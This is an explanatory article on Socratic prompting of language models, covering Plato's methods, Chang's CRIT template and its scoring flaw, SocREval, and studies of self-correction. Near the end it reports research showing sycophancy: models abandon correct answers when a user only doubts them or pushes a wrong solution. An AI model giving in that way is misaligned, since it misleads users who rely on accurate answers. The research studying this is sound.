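# Socratic prompting of large language models: its effects on reasoning, on teaching and on serving the user's purpose

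## What is Socratic prompting?

Socratic prompting is a way of using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that relies mainly on questions instead of plain instructions. It is named after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who in Plato's dialogues questions people about things they claim to know. A person or another program can question a model to improve its answer, or a model can question a person to help them learn.

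One problem can illustrate both a user questioning a model and a model questioning a pupil. A shirt costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, and the task is to find its original price. Someone in a hurry adds 20 percent to $80 and gets $96. If a model makes this mistake, the user can ask what a 20 percent discount on $96 would leave. The model works out $76.80, which does not match the $80 in the problem, and may reach the right price, $100, on a second attempt. If a pupil makes the mistake, a model acting as tutor can ask the same question, and the pupil does the subtraction and notices that something is wrong.

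The wording is identical, but success means something different in each case. When a user questions a model, success means an accurate answer, and $100 is correct. A pupil who writes down $100 may still have learned nothing, so success there means being able to solve a similar problem later without a tutor, such as one with a 30 percent discount. A technique can help with one and not the other. Dictating the answer, for example, is the fastest way to get the pupil to write the right number, but the pupil may not learn how to work it out. Users also want more than accuracy from a model. A shopkeeper who asked about the shirt in order to reprice a whole rack needs the rule more than the number, so a correct answer may not be enough.

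### Models and prompts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word and adding it to the text. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) distinguishes prompting, which guides an already trained model through its input, from the older practice of fine-tuning, which trains the model further for each task. OpenAI made prompting popular with GPT-3, released in 2020.

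A prompt template is a reusable prompt with slots. A shop could store the question "What is [price] after a discount of [discount]?" and have a program fill in both slots for each item. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The application's developer usually writes it, and the user may never see it. A developer building a tutor would put the instruction to guide pupils with questions in the system prompt, so that it applies to the whole conversation.

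In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For the shirt, the model would write that the sale price is 80 percent of the old price, so the old price is 80 divided by 0.8, which is 100. The steps help because a model predicts from all the text so far, including its own, so it can use each step in working out the next. The method was unreliable at first. Chang put its error rate on simple math problems at 47 percent with the models of that time.

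Researchers first tested most Socratic techniques in 2022 and 2023, on models such as GPT-3 that tended to answer immediately unless the prompt asked for steps. Since late 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, which they train, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to work through intermediate steps without being asked. A reasoning model may try an approach, check it and start over before the user sees an answer. A question that made GPT-3 check its arithmetic may therefore only repeat a check that a reasoning model has already made, so the gains from the early tests may not carry over to reasoning models.

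### The Greek terms

Researchers who write Socratic prompts have borrowed terms from Plato, sometimes without keeping the terms' full meaning.

Definition is the simplest of the Socratic techniques. In Harold North Fowler's translation of Plato's *Euthyphro* (1914), Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a hired workman and claims to know exactly what is holy. Socrates asks him what holiness is, and Euthyphro replies that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer. Socrates objects that this is one holy act among many, and that he wanted the feature that makes all holy acts holy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* lists three requirements for an acceptable answer: the feature must belong to every case, it must belong to nothing else, and it must explain why the cases are what they are. For example, a figure is a triangle because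 it has three straight sides, not because it delights geometers, even if every triangle does.

Euthyphro next defines the holy as what is dear to the gods, and Socrates tests the definition by elenchus, or cross-examination. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates the Greek word as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the partner must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and he, not any audience, judges the outcome. Euthyphro agrees that holy and unholy are opposites and that the gods quarrel. He also agrees that they must quarrel about right and wrong, since arithmetic and measurement would settle other disputes. Each group of gods loves what it thinks good and hates the opposite. The same act is therefore dear to some gods and hateful to others, so by Euthyphro's definition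 it is both holy and unholy.

Gregory Vlastos used the name "the problem of the elenchus" for the question of what Socrates proves when he refutes someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469—399 B.C.E.)* explains the problem with a partner who claims W and then agrees to X, Y and Z, which together contradict W. At least one of the four is false, but Socrates has not shown that X, Y and Z are true, so it is unclear why W should be rejected. Vlastos thought that Socrates had an answer, because his own moral beliefs had survived every such test and he could fairly keep them. Other scholars think that an elenchus only exposes confusion. The *Euthyphro* gives them some support, because Socrates refutes Euthyphro using stories of quarrelling gods that he admits he finds hard to accept. The shirt problem is easier because the $80 is given, so the $96 that conflicts with it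 must be wrong. Many questions that people put to language models include no such given fact, and a contradiction in the model's answers then leaves open which answer is wrong.

Maieutics, from the Greek for midwifery, is questioning meant to draw out what the answerer already knows or believes. The idea comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, available in English on Perseus, where Socrates says that he is a midwife's son and practises her art on minds. He has no wisdom of his own to pass on, and those who make progress in his company do so because they "have found in themselves many fair things". For Socrates, the greatest part of the art is testing whether the newborn idea is genuine. When Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is perception, Socrates praises him for speaking up and at once suggests that they find out whether the idea is real offspring or "a mere wind-egg", an egg that will never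 hatch. Modern summaries often leave out this test. Chang, for example, defines maieutics as helping people bring out knowledge they already possess. Maieutics in the full sense also includes the test, or elenchus, so questions that only encourage a pupil or a model to say more are incomplete as maieutics.

Dialectic has the loosest meaning. The Greek verb behind it ordinarily means to converse, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Plato also used the term for reasoning back to first principles and for sorting things into kinds. Writers on prompting mostly use it to mean an exchange of opposing views. A passage of Plato's *Meno*, in the text on Perseids, uses the word in a more useful sense. Socrates has defined shape as what always accompanies color, and Meno objects that someone might not know what color is. Socrates could tell a hostile opponent to refute the definition,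 but he says that the more dialectical way among friends is to answer truly and also to "make use of those points which the questioned person acknowledges he knows".

Counterfactual questions, which ask what would follow if some fact were different, are a modern addition by Chang to the techniques he drew from the Socratic tradition. Plato's Socrates does argue from hypotheses in the *Meno*, but he asks what follows if an unproven claim is true, not what would follow if a known fact were different.

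### The slave boy and the leading question

The *Meno* is the most famous illustration both of the idea that questions can draw knowledge out of a person and of the suspicion that the questions supply that knowledge. Meno, who has failed to define virtue, complains that nobody can search for what he does not know, because he would not recognize it if he found it. Socrates answers that the soul has lived many times and already learned everything, so what people call learning is recollection. To prove it, he offers to question one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry.

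In W.R.M. Lamb's translation, the first part of which is on Perseus, Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides. The boy works out that its area is four square feet and that a square twice the size would have eight. He says the larger square's side is clearly double, or four feet. Socrates points out to Meno that he is only asking questions, not teaching. He then extends the drawing, and the boy sees that a four-foot side gives four of the original squares, or sixteen square feet. The correct length must be between two and four feet, so the boy tries three and gets nine square feet. When Socrates asks for another answer, the boy swears that he does not know. Socrates counts this as progress because the boy previously thought he knew and would have said so to any audience, but now has a reason to look further.

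The side the boy needs is the square root of 8, about 2.83 feet, which no whole number or fraction equals exactly. Socrates allows for this by telling him that he may point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length.

In Plato's *Meno* (1924), Socrates then puts four of the two-foot squares together and draws a diagonal across each. He asks whether the line cuts each square in half, and the boy says yes. The four diagonals enclose a new square, standing on its point in the middle of the figure. When Socrates asks how large it is, the boy does not understand, so Socrates breaks the question into smaller ones. The new square contains four of the halves and the original contains two, so the new square has twice the area, eight square feet, and its side is the diagonal of the original.

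In his *History of Western Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell objected that Socrates has to ask "leading questions which any judge would disallow" (quoted in the 2016 blog post *Bertrand Russell on the Theory of Recollection in Plato’s Phaedo and Meno*). The objection matters because Socrates' proof depends on the boy's independence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list as one premise of the argument that the boy answered from his own opinions and that nobody told him what to say.

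Russell's complaint is much stronger against the end of the lesson than against its beginning. The boy came up with four feet and three feet himself, and he gave up each answer because of a multiplication he could do. Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, judged that this part proved, for all practical purposes, that both answers were wrong. But the boy never mentions the diagonal. Socrates draws it, asks about it and names it, and the boy mostly says yes. Vlastos made nearly the same distinction in a passage quoted in *Gregory Vlastos’ Socrates and Nietzsche’s Critique of Metaphysics*, where he says that elenchus can show the boy that he is wrong but "does not begin to bring him to the truth he seeks".

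The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, an article on the *Meno*, concedes that Socrates asks leading questions and at one point shows the boy the answer by means of a question. It adds that the boy still has to follow the reasoning, and that he comes to see how the surprising answer follows from things he already believed. He can see for himself that a diagonal halves a square, and he can count halves. He also doesn't agree to everything, since he says no when Socrates asks whether four times is the same as double. On this reading, the boy checked for himself an idea that Socrates had supplied. That is enough to answer Meno's complaint that learning is impossible, but it is not evidence of a previous life.

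Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are "like a dream", and that he would need the same questions many times and in many forms before he understood the matter as exactly as anyone. Vlastos likewise held that the boy did not end by knowing the theorem, but would have if the questioning had gone on. Marshall (2019), in *Socrates’ defensible devices in Plato’s Meno*, warns that a teacher who hands over ready-made arguments for students to agree to may take away their chance to think for themselves. He still thinks the practice is sometimes worth that risk, but he also describes a friend in his sixties who can print a document from written instructions and does not know what to do when the printer switches to double-sided.

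This old dispute suggests testing any Socratic prompt by whether the question drew out something the answerer already had or supplied it. Suppose a model says that an item sold for $80 after a 20 percent discount originally cost $96. Asking what 20 percent off $96 would leave uses only the problem and the model's answer, whereas asking "Shouldn't you divide 80 by 0.8?" gives the solution. If the model corrects itself after the second question, the credit belongs to the user, who could not have asked it without knowing the answer. A questioning technique for models should therefore be usable by someone who doesn't know the answer. With a pupil, agreement is poor evidence of understanding, because people also agree to suggestions they have not understood. The tutor can make a wrong suggestion and see whether the pupil objects or, better, set a new problem a few days later without asking any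 guiding questions.

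## How do templates that combine several Socratic techniques work?

A combined template is a series of prompts that apply different Socratic techniques in a fixed order. The model's answer to one prompt fills a slot in a later one. Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, designed an early one for judging written arguments. Other researchers have since used techniques he listed to grade a model's reasoning and to build an assistant for scientists.

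### Chang's list

Chang lists ten techniques: definition, generalization, induction, elenchus, hypothesis elimination, maieutics, dialectic, recollection, irony and analogy. Generalization draws a principle from a pattern in observations or theories. Induction is similar but relies only on empirical evidence, so its results are less certain. Hypothesis elimination tests a claim against evidence and counterexamples. Irony exposes the gap between what people claim to understand and what they do understand.

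He drops irony and analogy because models may not understand figurative language. He drops recollection because of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which he gives as 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for ChatGPT and 8,000 for GPT-3. This reason for dropping recollection is weak, because recollection in the *Meno* concerns what the pupil knew before the conversation began. The nearest equivalent in a model is what it learned in training, which the context window doesn't limit.

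Chang recommends five of the remaining seven techniques for checking facts and arguments: definition, elenchus, dialectic, hypothesis elimination and generalization. He recommends the other two, maieutics and induction, for creative work, along with counterfactual questions, which he added himself.

Chang's example of maieutics is a conversation about a Taiwanese idiom, "planting gourd yields cucumber". GPT-3's first explanation was that effort does not always bring the expected result. Chang replied that this was half right, because gourds cost much more than cucumbers and the farmer also loses money. He then asked for versions with other plants, and GPT-3 produced strawberry and raspberry. When he told it to consider price, its output included truffle and mushroom, but also lobster and crab. He told it that nobody can plant a lobster, and it changed the verb to "catching". GPT-3 handled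 an analogy in this conversation, which Chang had doubted it could do. The conversation is a poor example of maieutics, though, because he supplied the points about price and lobsters himself.

### The critical-reading template

Chang calls his template CRIT, short for Critical Reading Inquisitive Template. He intends it for research papers, opinion pieces and news, not for novels or poetry. It has eight steps, shown here with shortened versions of his prompts.

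| Step | Technique | Sample prompt or action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the claim | Definition | "What is the conclusion in document [document]?" |
| 2. Find the reasons | Definition | "What are the supporting reasons" of [conclusion]? |
| 3. Test each reason | Elenchus | "How strongly does reason [reason] support [conclusion]"? Rate validity and source credibility from 1 to 10. |
| 4. Find rival reasons | Dialectic | "Is there a counterargument against [argument]? If so, provide counter reasons." |
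| 5. Test each rival reason | Dialectic | Repeat step 3 with the rival reason in the slot. |
| 6. Combine the ratings | None | Calculate one score for the document. |
| 7. Justify the ratings | Maieutics | For every reason and rival reason, "justify the validity score" and the credibility score. |
| 8. Change the context | Counterfactual | "What if the main event in the text occurred in Asia" and not in Europe? |

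In steps 1 and 2, definition means explaining the terms of the request. The first prompt includes a hint that the conclusion may be in the last paragraph or near words such as "in summary", and the second explains that a reason can be a theory, evidence or an opinion.

Step 3 has more parts than the table shows. Before asking for ratings, the user asks what evidence supports the reason and whether it is a theory, an opinion, a statistic or a claim from another source. If it is a claim from another source, the program finds that source and runs the whole template on it. An article that cites a report that cites a survey would need three runs. The pseudo-code has a gap here, because each run ends in one score but step 3 requires two, one for validity and one for credibility.

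Chang calls this step elenchus, but it is closer to a lawyer's questioning about evidence than to Socrates' questioning of Euthyphro, because no prompt in CRIT asks the model to look for contradictions. Elsewhere Chang suggests asking the model the same question in several wordings and checking whether its answers conflict, which is closer to what Socrates does.

One advantage of CRIT's questions is that a reader can ask them without knowing whether the argument is good. Their order is less helpful, because the model gives a rating in step 3 but doesn't write the justification for it until step 7, too late to improve the rating.

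### The advertising example

Chang demonstrates CRIT on a paragraph from the textbook *Asking the Right Questions*. The paragraph's conclusion is that advertising to children should be regulated, as tobacco and alcohol advertising already is. The reasons given are that advertisers make commercials look like cartoons, that children often cannot tell the two apart or understand that the products cost money, and that many commercials promote unhealthy food.

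GPT-3 found the conclusion and three supporting reasons. It rated the reason about blurring the line between shows and commercials 8 for validity and 8 for credibility, and it rated the other two 9 and 9. Chang turns the ratings into fractions, multiplies validity by credibility for each reason, and takes the average:

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 3 = (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.753, or 75 percent.

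He considers this a high score. GPT-3 also offered a rival reason, that regulation would be difficult to put into practice, and rated it 6 and 6. Chang dismissed it because of its low validity and left it out of the 75 percent. His general formula, however, includes rival reasons:

Γ = Σ (γ × θ) / n

Here Γ is the document's score, γ is validity, θ is credibility, and n is the total number of reasons and rival reasons. The sum adds both kinds. Including the rival reason gives (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.36) / 4, or 65.5 percent, the same score that a fourth, weaker reason in favor of regulation would have given.

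The fault is clearest when the rival reason is strong. If GPT-3 had rated it 9 and 9, the score would have risen to about 77 percent, so a strong objection would have made the article look better than no objection. Any rival reason raises the score if the product of its two ratings exceeds the average for the supporting reasons, while a weaker one lowers it.

The simplest repair is to subtract rival reasons instead of adding them, so that stronger objections lower the score more. But every objection still increases n, so even a worthless one lowers the score by about 19 points. Averaging the supporting and rival reasons separately, then subtracting the rival average from the supporting one, fixes both problems. The table compares the three calculations for the advertising paragraph.

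| Rival reason's ratings | Formula as printed | Rival subtracted, same n | Separate averages, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival reason | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 56.8% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| 6 and 6 | 65.5% | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| 9 and 9 | 76.8% | 36.3% | −5.7% |

A negative score in the last column means that the objection outweighs the article's case.

Chang treats the 6 in his example as the strength of the objection, since he calls the objection too weak to matter. The plus sign in the printed formula makes some sense if step 5 is read literally instead. Step 5 reuses the prompt from step 3, so it has the model rate how strongly the rival reason *supports* the conclusion. A devastating objection would then get a 1 and lower the average. But this reading mishandles credibility. An objection with a validity of 1 would add 0.09 to the sum if its source rated 9, and only 0.01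 if its source rated 1, so an objection from the less trustworthy source would lower the average more.

The ratings are also doubtful. The paragraph cites no sources, yet GPT-3 rated the credibility of its sources at 8 or 9 and called them strong. In all four pairs the credibility rating equals the validity rating, which suggests that GPT-3 did not judge the two separately. The published conversation also omits the questions about the type of evidence, which might have revealed that there were no sources to rate.

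### What the pilot tested

Chang's pilot study used textbook exercises with established answers to examine the template's limitations and whether to send its prompts one by one or all together. Both methods gave results of similar quality for short documents and similar scores on multiple-choice reading questions. For long articles, sending the prompts one by one produced clearer and better organized output.

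These findings concern how to deliver the template. The pilot didn't test whether the template works, because it had no control condition in which GPT-3 was given the same exercises with a plain request, such as "Evaluate this argument", and its answers were compared with the textbook's. The rest of Chang's evidence consists of example conversations, including one in which GPT-3 rewrites part of Genesis. He also remarks that GPT-3 seemed to do better when it was told the user's purpose, but he bases this on similar examples. He planned a larger study that would add and delete prompts to see which made a difference.

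Chang later used CRIT mainly to judge debates between models. In his debate system *SocraSynth* (2024), CRIT rates an argument for "reasonableness" instead of truth. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) simplified the rating to an equally weighted average of scores for evidence, logic and relevance. Rival reasons no longer enter the average, so a strong objection cannot raise it. The judge is from a different company's model family than the debaters, because models tend to favor their own writing.

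The simplified judge is fairly consistent. On 150 arguments, three judge models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Replacing the main judge changed the winner in two or three of 100 debates. But agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, and Chang and Chang leave comparison with human experts to future work. They do test the ratings' value indirectly. Their system, which gives more weight to the debater with better ratings, put the right diagnosis first in 77.8 percent of medical cases. With equal weights, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points according to the main text and by 2 according to the appendix.

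Chang and Chang (2026) went further in *TRACE* and gave up on a single measure, holding that "no objective scalar of reasoning quality exists". They propose a structured record of a claim, its evidence, the objections to it and the verdict. In their restatement of CRIT, dialectic is the search for whatever would "defeat or weaken the claim", a role that the plus sign in the 2023 formula did not give it. They provide worked illustrations and a plan for tests, but no test results.

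### SocREval: a test with a control

In *SOCREVAL*, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) made the comparison that Chang's pilot lacked. They wanted GPT-4 to grade other models' reasoning without seeing a human-written reference solution. They asked it to grade 756 responses from 1 to 5. Experts had already graded these responses, which versions of GPT-3 had given to questions from four sets: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) and Cosmos QA (common sense about everyday situations).

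The plain prompt asked whether the response answered the question "in a well-justified manner" and included one graded example. To this He and colleagues added one or more of three techniques:

- For definition, they told GPT-4 to consider both the explanation and the answer.
- For maieutics, they told it to write an analysis of the response before giving a grade.
- For dialectic, they told it to answer the question itself first and compare.

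They left out elenchus, which they understood, as Chang did, to mean a search for supporting evidence. Their questions already included all the necessary information, so GPT-4 had no evidence to look for. They thought elenchus might matter for questions without enough context. Elenchus in Plato's sense, cross-examination, would have suited their task, because a chain of reasoning can contradict itself even when it needs no outside evidence.

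The measure of success was Somers' D. Among pairs of responses that the experts graded differently, D is the share that GPT-4 puts in the same order as the experts minus the share it puts in the opposite order. A D of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If GPT-4 never gave tied grades, a D of 0.40 would mean that it ordered 70 percent of the pairs correctly, and 0.58 would mean 79 percent.

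| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Definition only | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Maieutics only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dialectic only | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| All except definition | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
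| All except maieutics | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All except dialectic | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The combination raised the average from 0.40 to 0.58 at a little over twice the cost. When He and colleagues reworded the prompt or changed the example, the average across six versions was 0.57 in both cases. Much of the improvement came from better grading of wrong answers, which GPT-4 tended to grade too generously with the plain prompt.

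The last three rows of the table are ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. On average, removing any technique made the grades worse, but the effect depended heavily on the task. Dialectic mattered most in arithmetic, probably because a grader who has solved the problem has a number to compare with. Maieutics mattered most for e-SNLI. For Cosmos QA, no removal made the grades worse, and removing dialectic improved them slightly.

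Writing an analysis first can make GPT-4's scoring better or worse, as two cases show. In one problem, two girls each take a sixth of 24 liters of water and a boy takes 6 liters. The response subtracted only one girl's 4 liters. GPT-4 gave the response a 4 with the plain prompt, but with maieutics it identified the mistake and gave a 2, as the experts had. In another problem, a player scores 4 points and then 25 percent more, and the response correctly gave 5 for the second period. When asked for an analysis first, GPT-4 wrote that the result was 5 when it should have been 5, and gave the perfect response a 2.

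The experiment is good evidence that these additions helped GPT-4 as a grader in 2023. It is weaker evidence that questioning helps, because all three additions are instructions. The maieutics prompt is close to chain-of-thought prompting, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and has little in common with the maieutic prompting of Jung and colleagues, which builds a tree of explanations. The experiment did not include a prompt that made GPT-4 write as much without Socratic steps, so the extra writing may account for part of the gain. A reasoning model may take these steps without being told to.

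### The Socratic agent for science

*Towards Philosophical Reasoning with Agentic LLMs* (2025) describes an assistant for scientists that runs on a single system prompt. The prompt combines definition, analogy, hypothesis elimination and other techniques, including one that Chang had discarded. An earlier guide for chemists, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Socratic Methods in Prompting Large Language Models* (2025), gave examples of similar combinations. The newer paper also reports that experts rated the assistant's answers deeper and clearer than ordinary ones, and that the assistant scored 97.15 percent on a benchmark.

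The abstract has two versions, which name the benchmark differently. The July 2025 preprint calls it the "ARC Challenge dataset" and describes the score as state of the art. The journal version of *Towards Philosophical Reasoning with Agentic LLMs* calls it the "abstraction and reasoning corpus challenge dataset" and omits the state-of-the-art claim. These are unrelated tests that share an abbreviation. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one.

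The 97 percent score is almost certainly for the school science questions, usually called "ARC Challenge", which suit an assistant for scientists. On the grid puzzles, that score without tools or further training would have been far above anything leading models had achieved by mid-2025. The journal version probably spells out "ARC" wrongly.

If so, 97.15 percent is much less impressive than it looks. OpenAI had already reported 96.3 percent on ARC-Challenge for GPT-4 in March 2023, using a prompt with 25 worked examples and no Socratic techniques. With so few questions left to get right, even a very good prompt could hardly have raised the score much. Neither abstract gives the same model's score without the Socratic prompt, so the abstracts don't show how much the prompt contributed.

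### Testing the parts separately

Since 2025, a few studies have removed or isolated parts of larger questioning systems, although none has done so for Chang's full list. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tests a system that diagnoses problems by proposing several explanations, asking follow-up questions and updating its assessment as evidence comes in. The complete system scored 79.2 for its final diagnoses. The score fell to 72.8 without the structured investigation procedure and to 74.0 without counterfactual critique, a step that challenges the leading explanation and looks for evidence to distinguish it from the alternatives. It fell to 76.5 without the step that adds new hypotheses, and only to 78.5 without the numerical updating of each hypothesis's weight.

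The critique's large effect fits the idea behind CRIT's search for rival reasons. It also suggests a way to use objections without CRIT's averaging, since an objection here leads to a search for more evidence.

Adding parts to a template does not always improve it. *Findings of MEGA* (2025) reports tests of a method for explaining mathematics that includes Socratic sub-questions, using two models and two sets of problems. In all four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy was higher at the Socratic stage than with the full method. The Socratic stage had mixed results compared with chain-of-thought prompting, partly because the models sometimes made a mistake in a sub-question.

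*Socrates*, a 2026 test of AI agents that carry out machine-learning research, comes closest to isolating the effect of the questions. One agent does the work, and a second agent, which has no tools, advises it only by asking questions. The idea is that models often fail to apply what they know, and that a question brings the relevant knowledge into the text, where the working agent can use it. The questioned agent improved its score on four of five tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from data-science competitions, and the average improvement across all five was 55.9 percent.

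An improvement over working alone could come from just having a second agent, so the study also included an ordinary adviser acting as a research supervisor. The question-only adviser did better than the ordinary one on four of the five tasks. This is the right comparison, but five tasks are very few. If a coin toss decided each task, the question-only adviser would still win at least four of the five about 19 percent of the time.

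## Does cross-examining a model make its answers more accurate?

Cross-examination raises a model's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. In tests since 2023, bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" and requests to double-check have often lowered accuracy. Asking separate questions about the facts behind an answer has worked better.

Writers on prompting use "elenchus" or "cross-examination" for at least four practices, which differ in what the questioner adds to the conversation. In the examples below, the model has given $96 as the shirt's original price.

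| Practice | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge prompt | "Are you sure?" | A hint of doubt |
| Request for a self-check | "Review your answer and look for mistakes." | An instruction to do more work |
| Questioning by a second model | A second model asks what a 20 percent discount on $96 would leave. | A choice of what to check |
| Questioning with outside evidence | "The old price tag reads $100. Does your answer fit?" | New information about the shirt |

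Questioning by a second model comes closest to what Socrates does with Euthyphro, because the questioner looks for a contradiction among the answers.

### When questioning raises accuracy

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is right, and that someone then questions every answer. Let a be the share of right answers that become wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that become right. The questioning spoils pa of all the answers and repairs (1 − p)b of them, so accuracy changes by

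(1 − p)b − pa

Accuracy therefore rises only if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p), the ratio of right to wrong answers at the start. If the model starts out right half the time, b only has to exceed a, but if it starts out right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), b must be more than nine times a.

The same questions can make a weak model more accurate but a strong one less accurate. For example, a questioner might get a model to correct 40 percent of its wrong answers but also to change 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are right at first, the model gains 20 right answers and loses 2.5, which leaves 67.5. If 90 are right at first, it gains 4 and loses 4.5, which leaves 89.5.

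Questioning raises accuracy only when p is below b/(a + b), which is about 89 percent for the imaginary questioner. A model that is right 90 percent of the time cannot gain if a is above one ninth, about 11 percent, even if it repairs every mistake (b = 1).

### Asking a model to check itself

In 2023, several teams reported that models solved more problems after reviewing their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the review once the answer was right. The review therefore couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and any correction raised the score.

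Huang and colleagues repeated the reviews with and without the answer key. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, with the key | Two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
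| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gain on CommonSenseQA is less impressive than it looks, because each question has only five options. Suppose a program checked GPT-3.5's answers against the answer key and replaced each wrong one with a random guess among the remaining options. Two guesses per wrong answer would correct about half the mistakes and raise accuracy from 75.8 percent to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers.

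GPT-4 answered 95.5 percent of GSM8K problems correctly before review, so even a perfect review could have added only 4.5 points. For review to raise accuracy at all, the share of wrong answers it corrected (b) had to be more than 21 times the share of right answers it made wrong (a).

Rewording the review request did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried three versions on GPT-4 Turbo, which initially answered 91.5 percent of 200 GSM8K problems correctly. After one review, it scored between 88.0 and 91.0 percent. The best version, which asked it to verify the answer and explain, led to one fewer correct answer. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0 percent to between 43.5 and 58.0 percent. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and suggested that a request for review can make a model change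 an answer that was already its best.

Some of the earlier gains from self-correction came from an incomplete first prompt. In one writing task, a published method raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 through repeated self-correction, but its feedback prompts described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

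A review also requires extra calls to the model, for a total of three with one round and five with two. A fair comparison therefore gives the alternative the same number of calls. The usual alternative is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and a program takes the most common answer. With nine responses per problem, self-consistency raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7 percent for a single response to 88.2 percent. A debate among three copies of the model, which also used nine responses, raised it only to 83.0 percent.

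*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) reports a modest gain from self-review in a small model without built-in reasoning. The model solved a problem, criticized its solution and then revised it. Accuracy rose from 47.2 to 50.6 percent, with three calls instead of one. A gain is easier at that starting accuracy because the share of wrong answers corrected (b) only has to exceed about 0.9 times the share of right answers made wrong (a).

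The same study tested voting over six answers, which reached 64.9 percent when the sampling allowed some randomness, against 56.2 percent without it. The two gains are hard to compare because the starting accuracy differed between the experiments and voting took about 13 calls, including those for one model to extract each final answer and another to choose the winner. A third method accepted only solutions on which two different models agreed. It did not raise accuracy, and it is more useful for deciding which answers a person should check.

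### Challenging an answer

A challenge prompt gives the model even less information than a request for review. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions, and followed each answer with one of five challenges. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

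Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, yet every model lost accuracy, as the gain condition predicts for models that are usually right. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. It started with an average accuracy of 88.4 percent, so it needed a ratio of about 7.6 to break even, and it lost 6.4 points. It corrected fewer than 30.3 percent of its wrong answers, because some changed into other wrong answers.

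The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9 points, about as much as a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. None of these challenges contains a reason, so the larger losses suggest sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Laban and colleagues reduced the loss by about 60 percent in one small model by training it further on artificial conversations.

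Users who disagree with a model often give reasons, including bad ones. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, took problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly and had it debate a second copy of ChatGPT, which played a user with a wrong solution. They held two debates on each problem, one opened by each side. ChatGPT accepted a wrong answer in at least one debate on 41.6 percent of the GSM8K problems, and in both debates on 6.7 percent.

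Uncertainty does not fully explain these failures. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT solve each problem nine more times. ChatGPT still gave up the right answer in at least one debate for 35.1 percent of the GSM8K problems that it got right every time. The experiment measures only how often the model abandons right answers, because it includes no wrong answers for the debate to correct.

### Do recent models still give in?

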